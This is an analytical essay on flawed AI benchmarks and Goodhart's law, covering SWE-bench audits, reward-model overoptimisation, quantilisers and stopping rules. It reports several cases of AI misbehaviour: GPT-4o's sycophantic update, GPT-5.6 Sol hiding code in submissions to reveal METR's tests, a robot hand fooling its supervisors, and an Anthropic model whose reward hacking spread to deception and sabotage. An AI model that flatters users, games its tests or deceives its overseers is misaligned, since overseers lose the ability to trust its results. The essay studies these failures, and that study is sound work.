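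OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4 per cent of the problems to be seriously flawed. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description did not specify. In one of these, the description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

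The engineers judged the tests by reading the task, without a perfect set of tests for comparison or a ranking of all possible repairs. Any programmer can see that a repair shouldn't fail because its author didn't guess a name. Outsiders can check the published examples in the same way, which makes the findings easier to trust even though OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail.

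The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that the model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. An audit of failures is also a poor way to find tests that accept bad repairs, because problems with such tests tend to look solved.

High scores can also reveal a fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The model's written reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description didn't mention, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The problems and their solutions are public, and the model's training data evidently included information about some of them.

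OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers, working in groups of five per task, identified 249. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little and so accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers reported more than twice as often. People can therefore recognise clear faults without a complete standard, but the number they find depends partly on who reviews the tasks.

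Models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent on these tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Incomplete tests or cheating could explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the set after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' past changes.

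### An update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the company had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tested it in conversation said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers and completed the release on 25 April.

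The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, and later wrote that the testers had noticed a problem that its metrics did not detect.

The testers could not say what was wrong, but OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which they knew well, already discouraged sycophancy. The company had no measure of sycophancy among the checks that a model must pass before release. Comparing the metrics would not have shown that the update was a failure, because they all indicated that users liked the model. To call it a failure, someone had to judge that pleasing users matters less than how flattery affects them.

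One case is weak evidence of how far to trust such unease. OpenAI describes an occasion when the testers were right, but we don't know how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Experienced people can also miss a fault. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have given 26.9 per cent.

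### Three time horizons for one model

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In June 2026, METR reported three very different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026).

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
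|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines "cheating" as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

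Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when a woman is barefoot and over 3,000 when she puts on boots. One can distrust that scale without knowing her true weight, just as Regnault could reject disagreeing thermometers without knowing the bath's temperature.

The comparison is only partly right, because the three figures don't all estimate the same thing. Counting cheats as successes comes closer to measuring how long a task the model can pass by any means, while counting them as failures measures how long a task it passes within the rules. The second figure probably understates what the model could do honestly, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. If METR caught all the cheating, the model's honest ability should therefore lie between the lowest and highest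 figures, a very wide range. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it seems, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Better instruments would narrow the intervals, but someone would still have to choose which quantity to report. A person worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions may care a great deal about what it can achieve by cheating, while a person who wants to use it for programming may not. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits the programming use better. To judge the model's overall capability, METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models.

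### Having a standard and stating it

A school can find some faults in its reading test before anyone defines reading. It can give the test twice, or have two teachers mark the same papers, and compare the scores. These checks rely only on general rules of measurement, such as that a thing has one value at a time. A test that fails them is faulty whatever it is for, but a test that passes may still be consistently wrong. To find that out, the school needs a second measure, such as a teacher who listens to each child read, and some idea of which to trust if the results differ. If parents complain that the test ignores the pleasure of reading, the school also has to judge whether that pleasure matters.

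All three kinds of fault need a standard, but the person who notices a fault may be unable to state the standard. Most English speakers reject "a red big ball" without being able to give the rule for the order of adjectives. They still use the rule, and a linguist can work it out from the phrases they accept and reject. Parents who can't define good reading may also recognise it when they hear a child read.

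A critic's failure to state a standard is therefore no evidence that she lacks one. She may still lack one, since disliking something unfamiliar can feel much like applying a standard. One can test the critic as Regnault tested thermometers, by checking for agreement. If several people independently reach the same verdict, and each repeats it when only irrelevant details have changed, they are probably responding to something in the measure. But people with the same training may share a mistake, so agreement has the same weakness here as it had among air thermometers.

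Critics who state a standard only after reaching a verdict may choose one that fits it. The explanation of what was wrong with the GPT-4o update is more convincing because the guideline against sycophancy came before the update. If no standard was recorded beforehand, one can still check whether the critic's standard gives sensible results in cases the critic hadn't considered.

Believers in a true ranking can accept all of this and say that the critic has sensed a ranking she can't yet describe. Steiner could say that the critic's standard forms only as she compares cases, so there was no complete ranking for her to sense. The engineers' agreement about the programming tests fits either account. But neither account supports the school's demand that parents define good reading before they complain.

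The school can also reasonably ask what the parents would use instead, but the parents can be right about the test without having an answer. OpenAI had good reasons to reject SWE-bench Verified, and it recommended a replacement at the same time. It withdrew that recommendation after auditing the replacement.

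## What each view implies for optimisation

People who design a machine to optimise a score have to settle more in advance than a school choosing a reading test. The school can drop the test at the end of the year if it hears complaints, but the machine may do a great deal before anyone complains. Designers who believe in a true ranking of outcomes can try to learn it, or at least estimate how far the score might depart from it. On the technical view, they need to know when the score stops serving their purpose. Designers who doubt that a single true ranking exists need to give the machine instructions that don't depend on one.

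### The reverse Goodhart problem

Trivially, maximising a proxy can't do more for the true goal than maximising the goal itself. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong points out that people usually mean something stronger by Goodhart's law. They expect the true goal to rise more slowly than the proxy as optimisation continues, and eventually to fall. This stronger claim is false for many pairs of proxy and goal.

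*All I know is Goodhart*, also by Armstrong, gives the example of a nail factory that counts straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails. Here U is the number of pieces and V is the number of nails. The figures below are invented and are in thousands per day.

| Effort to raise U | Pieces (U) | Nails (V) | 2U − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| High | 40 | 24 | 56 |
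| Extreme | 100 | 5 | 195 |

Between high and extreme effort, U rises by 60 and V falls by 19, so 2U − V rises by 139, more than twice as much as U. Whenever V falls while U rises, 2U − V rises by more than twice as much as U. A factory owner whose true goal was 2U − V would be happy with the proxy, and happier the harder the factory pursued it. At low effort all three columns agree, so we can't tell from the early record which goal the owner has.

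Several readers objected that 2U − V is contrived. It equals the number of nails plus twice the number of other pieces, so someone with this goal prefers a useless bit of wire to a nail. One reader compared Armstrong to a marksman who paints the target after firing. Another argued that Goodhart's law is about proxies that people choose only because they matched the goal in the past. U is not such a proxy for 2U − V, because it is part of the formula.

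Armstrong replied that the two goals are symmetrical. If we call the second one V′, then V is 2U − V′, and given U, neither is much harder to define than the other. They also have the same proxy. So neither the complexity of the goal nor the use of a proxy explains why we expect our own goals to behave like V.

The readers are right that nobody wants 2U − V, but they know this because they know what people want from a nail factory. Some less artificial goals also avoid the decline. If a government pursues the welfare of its worst-off citizen as a proxy for average welfare, and that citizen's welfare rises without limit, the average must rise without limit too. Another reader describes a game with a beginner's strategy and an expert's strategy, in which skill at the expert's strategy becomes a better guide to overall skill as it increases. Anyone who expects optimisation to cause harm is therefore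 already making a claim about what our values are like.

An optimiser can use that claim. Suppose the factory's machine thinks V and 2U − V equally likely to be the goal. Their average is U, so the machine maximises pieces of metal. If the owner adds that extreme effort would score lower on the true goal than low effort, the machine can rule out 2U − V and choose high effort, which yields the most nails. One such fact helps much less when there are many possible goals. A reader pointed out that the machine could find another extreme policy that the owner's warning doesn't cover, and the reply in the discussion concedes that a single bit of information can't help much.

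### When leaving something out is ruinous

A comment on the nail factory post describes someone who values two goods at x + 2y. Only x has ever varied, so they use x as the proxy. Both goods draw on a pool of 20 units. At the start x is 2 and y is 10, which is worth 22. An optimiser first uses the spare units to raise x to 10, which raises the value to 30. It then takes units from y until x is 20 and y is 0, which lowers the value to 20. If the person's values were 2x + y instead, with the same pool and proxy, the three states would be worth 14, 30 and 40, so the value would not decline.

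Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but physical limits force trade-offs. A robot is given a fixed proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then every such proxy, when optimised, eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level exactly when, for each level of utility, the possible states at or above that level fit inside a bounded region. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad.

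The condition fails for x + 2y if x can fall without limit, because swapping x for y, unit for unit, then raises the value indefinitely. A robot that maximised y would do no harm, although one that maximised x would. Under some technical assumptions, the condition does hold if each further unit of any attribute is worth less and less compared with what must be given up to get it. Most people's wants for food, company and sleep look like this, which is a reason to expect the decline, but the reason comes from those wants and not from the nature of proxies.

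Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. Limited attention keeps the sum of their squares to at most 100. Suppose the four start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 18. Revenue can rise to about 3.5 before anything else has to fall, which brings the total to 19.5. If the system then maximises only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't go below zero, the first two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with each at 5. The floor at zero keeps the loss modest here.

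Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose replacing the proxy regularly. At each stage the person includes the attributes that are currently worth most relative to the resources they use, and changes the list before the robot has changed the state much. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot is slow enough and doesn't waste resources. It also requires far less than a complete ranking, since the person only has to know which attributes matter most in the present state. But the robot must not prevent the person from changing its instructions.

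Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, draw a more drastic conclusion about fixed objectives that reward outcomes. They assume that the present world is much better than what a highly capable agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal. A robot with random settings falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange everything. Under their conditions, a safe objective must contain a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward. This minimum is the product of two factors, one that grows as agents become less likely to be able to bring about any given outcome and another that grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

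How alarming the bound is depends on the figures assumed. If an arbitrary goal scores 0.01 on a scale where safety requires 0.5, and an agent could bring about any particular outcome in one environment in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that specifying even one outcome takes terabytes and that the objective must cover millions or billions of outcomes.

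Their main theorem also treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. They extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes and argue that generalising within clusters is unlikely to help much. People's values surely have more pattern than that. A further, more encouraging theorem shows that, under a mild condition, however little information the objective contains, some objective and some limit on the agent's capability will together give better results than an uninformed policy.

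### Decline measured against a "gold" model

Researchers need a standard to measure the decline against. Asking people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. Their "gold" model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained for its InstructGPT system. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores.

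One way of optimising was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how far each had moved the model from its starting point by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d for its square root, the gold score under best-of-n followed

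R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises until d is α/2β and then falls, returning to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Under reinforcement learning the formula has the logarithm of d in place of the second d. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

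Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell later and more gently. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, since it only slows the rise in the expected gold score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests suggests the warning was sensible.

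The gold model is itself a proxy for people's judgement. The experiment shows that the two models' scores diverge, and Gao and colleagues stipulate that the larger model is right. They acknowledge that their set-up does not capture any gap between the labels and what people want. Steiner could describe the same result as a case of Relative Goodhart.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) keeps this design but uses GPT-4's verdicts on which answer is better as the stand-in, instead of the gold score. It covers methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula still fits the results.

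Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They imagine answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If people have compared M pairs, a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt, and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, then the gain in true quality is at most

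σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about the rest, so the model can do no better than the best suitable answer among those 2M. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting K at about log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p at one in a hundred, that is about 8, and doubling the data adds only 0.7. To double the attainable gain, the number of relevant comparisons would have to rise from 3,000 to roughly 80 trillion.

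In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the predicted dependence on data closely fitted the results. Collecting more comparisons is therefore useful advice for someone who wants to satisfy the source of those comparisons. If that source prefers flattery, more comparisons will teach the model to flatter better.

### Where optimisation turns the wrong way

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the decline geometrically. In the space of policies behind the hackability theorem, the policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction of fastest increase. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the face, and the new direction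 may lower the true reward.

A walker wants to go north, but her compass points north-east. She follows it until she is 10 kilometres north and 10 kilometres east of her start, where she meets a long fence. If she follows the fence to the right, she moves 1 kilometre south for every 2 kilometres east. By the compass she is still making progress, because she is getting further to the north-east overall. But after another 20 kilometres east, she is no further north than when she set out. The faulty compass helped her in open country and became harmful only at the fence.

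Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random networks of up to 512 states, and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and blended the two in various proportions to make proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure is weak evidence of how often people's goals would suffer.

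The stopping rule requires knowing only the largest angle θ by which the true reward's direction might differ from the proxy's, not the true reward itself. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its fastest possible rate. Along the fence, the walker's compass score rises at about 32 per cent of the rate in open country. Under the rule, she therefore stops there if the direction she wants might be more than about 18 degrees from north-east. The true difference is 45 degrees, so stopping is right. If she knew the compass was accurate to within 10 degrees, she would carry on under the rule, and that would also be right.

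The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. It stops optimisation as soon as *any* true reward within the angle θ would fall, even if most of the others would still rise. If the designer's estimate of θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the amount of training data or on expensive expert judgements. Someone who denies that there is one true reward can also use the rule, by making θ wide enough to include every account of people's values that seems reasonable. The guarantee then covers all of them at once, but optimisation stops earlier.

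### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Another approach compares the trained policy with one that people already accept. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues start from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward when the agent follows that policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is a stronger condition than hackability, which requires only that the two rewards disagree about some pair of policies, whether or not training reaches them.

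Their method subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy. To see why it works, measure the proxy P and the true reward T in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation. Then

P = rT + √(1 − r²) E,

where E is the part of the proxy that has nothing to do with T under that policy. A new policy can raise P by raising T, which is what the designer wants, or by raising E. It can raise the average of E only by visiting some situations more often than before and others less often, and the rise is at most D, the square root of the *chi-squared divergence* between the two patterns of visits. It follows that

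gain in T ≥ (gain in P − D √(1 − r²)) / r.

With a correlation of 0.8, the square root √(1 − 0.8²) is 0.6. If a policy raises the proxy by 3 and has a D of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.75. If D is 6, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee an improvement.

The designer has to know r, so someone must be able to judge at least a sample of ordinary behaviour by the true reward. The verdict also depends heavily on the reference policy. An agent that improves slightly on a very bad reference policy has not hacked its reward by this definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the definition and builds on the same framework, in which the true reward is still hidden.

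A *quantiliser*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, needs neither the true reward nor its correlation with the proxy. It starts with a trusted distribution, such as the plans that a careful manager might propose, with a probability p(a) for each plan a. It ranks the plans by the proxy, keeps the best-scoring ones that together have probability q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Each plan it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other plan becomes impossible. No plan's probability therefore rises above p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm from plan a, and harm is never negative, then

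expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution.

Suppose the manager is equally likely to pick any of 1,000 plans, one of which is ruinous. The manager's risk of picking the ruinous plan is one in a thousand. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser picks from the 100 best-scoring plans, so its risk is at most one in a hundred. If the ruinous plan has the highest score, a maximiser will always choose it. However, the quantiliser's choices score lower on average than the maximiser's. If the scores are normally distributed, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 above it.

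The inequality holds for every measure of harm at once, so people with different accounts of human values can each apply it to their own measure without agreeing on which is true. They do need to agree that the trusted distribution is acceptable, which is still a value judgement, though one about familiar behaviour. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it was. This guarantee is reassuring when n is 10 but very weak when n is 60,000.

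The guarantee also weakens when a quantiliser makes a series of choices. With q = 0.1, one choice can multiply the expected harm by 10, but three in a row can multiply it by 1,000. A designer can avoid this by applying the method once to complete plans, if there is a trusted distribution of them to sample from.

### Choosing for several rankings at once

A designer who can't decide between several candidate reward functions can have the optimiser pick the option whose lowest score on any of them is highest. The school's governors could use this rule if literacy's weight might be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Over that range, programme B's total never falls below 67.5, while D and F can each fall to 65, so the rule selects B without the governors having to agree on a weight. They still have to put the candidate functions on a common scale, because otherwise a function with very low scores throughout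 would determine every choice.

The result depends heavily on which functions the designer considers possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot may behave as badly as its proxy permits, it could make a tiny gain in an attribute that the proxy includes and an enormous loss in one that it omits. Switching the robot off at once, for a gain of zero, then gives the best worst case. Karwowski and colleagues get a more useful answer by considering only true rewards within an angle θ of the proxy. For the walker, with an angle of 45 degrees, the possible directions run from north to east. Her best worst case is the point where she met the fence, because moving along it in either direction would take her farther south or farther west.

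Steiner doesn't think that one of the candidates must be right, so he has less reason to guard against each of them. In *Goodhart*, the last post of his sequence, he looks for designs that are cautious about pushing the world into states where models of our values disagree. Such a design would decline the meal that nine models rated 2 and one rated 1,000 because the models disagree, even though averaging would favour it. This doesn't require establishing which model is correct.

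Steiner admits that avoiding unfamiliar states can be a serious drawback for anyone who wants large changes. A reader added that sometimes every option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, especially if we want machines to invent new technology. A hospital facing a new disease has no familiar treatment, and doing nothing would also lead to an unfamiliar state. The advice then has to become a matter of degree, so somebody must decide how much disagreement between models is too much, and whether disagreement about a patient's dignity should count as much as disagreement about her survival.

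Models can agree and still be wrong, so Steiner also suggests more supervision. The dolphins' trainers, for example, could have inspected the whole pool before handing out fish. Supervision works as long as the supervisors understand what they see. In one experiment, people tried to train a robot hand to pick up a ball, but it moved between the ball and the camera, which made them think it had succeeded.

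### Cheating with and without permission

All these methods change the optimiser's objective or how hard it optimises. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment that instead changed how the instructions described a behaviour. They trained a language model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to those tasks, including deception and sabotage. When the training instructions described the cheating as permitted, the model still cheated but showed far less of the other misbehaviour.

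One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns a general disregard for what people want, while a model with permission learns only a trick for passing tests. The study covers one company's models and a particular kind of task, and permission does not fix a program that passes its tests by cheating. But the study is a problem for any account of failure based only on scores. Both models cheated on the training tasks, and comparing the proxy with the true reward on those tasks alone would have given little reason to expect such different behaviour elsewhere.
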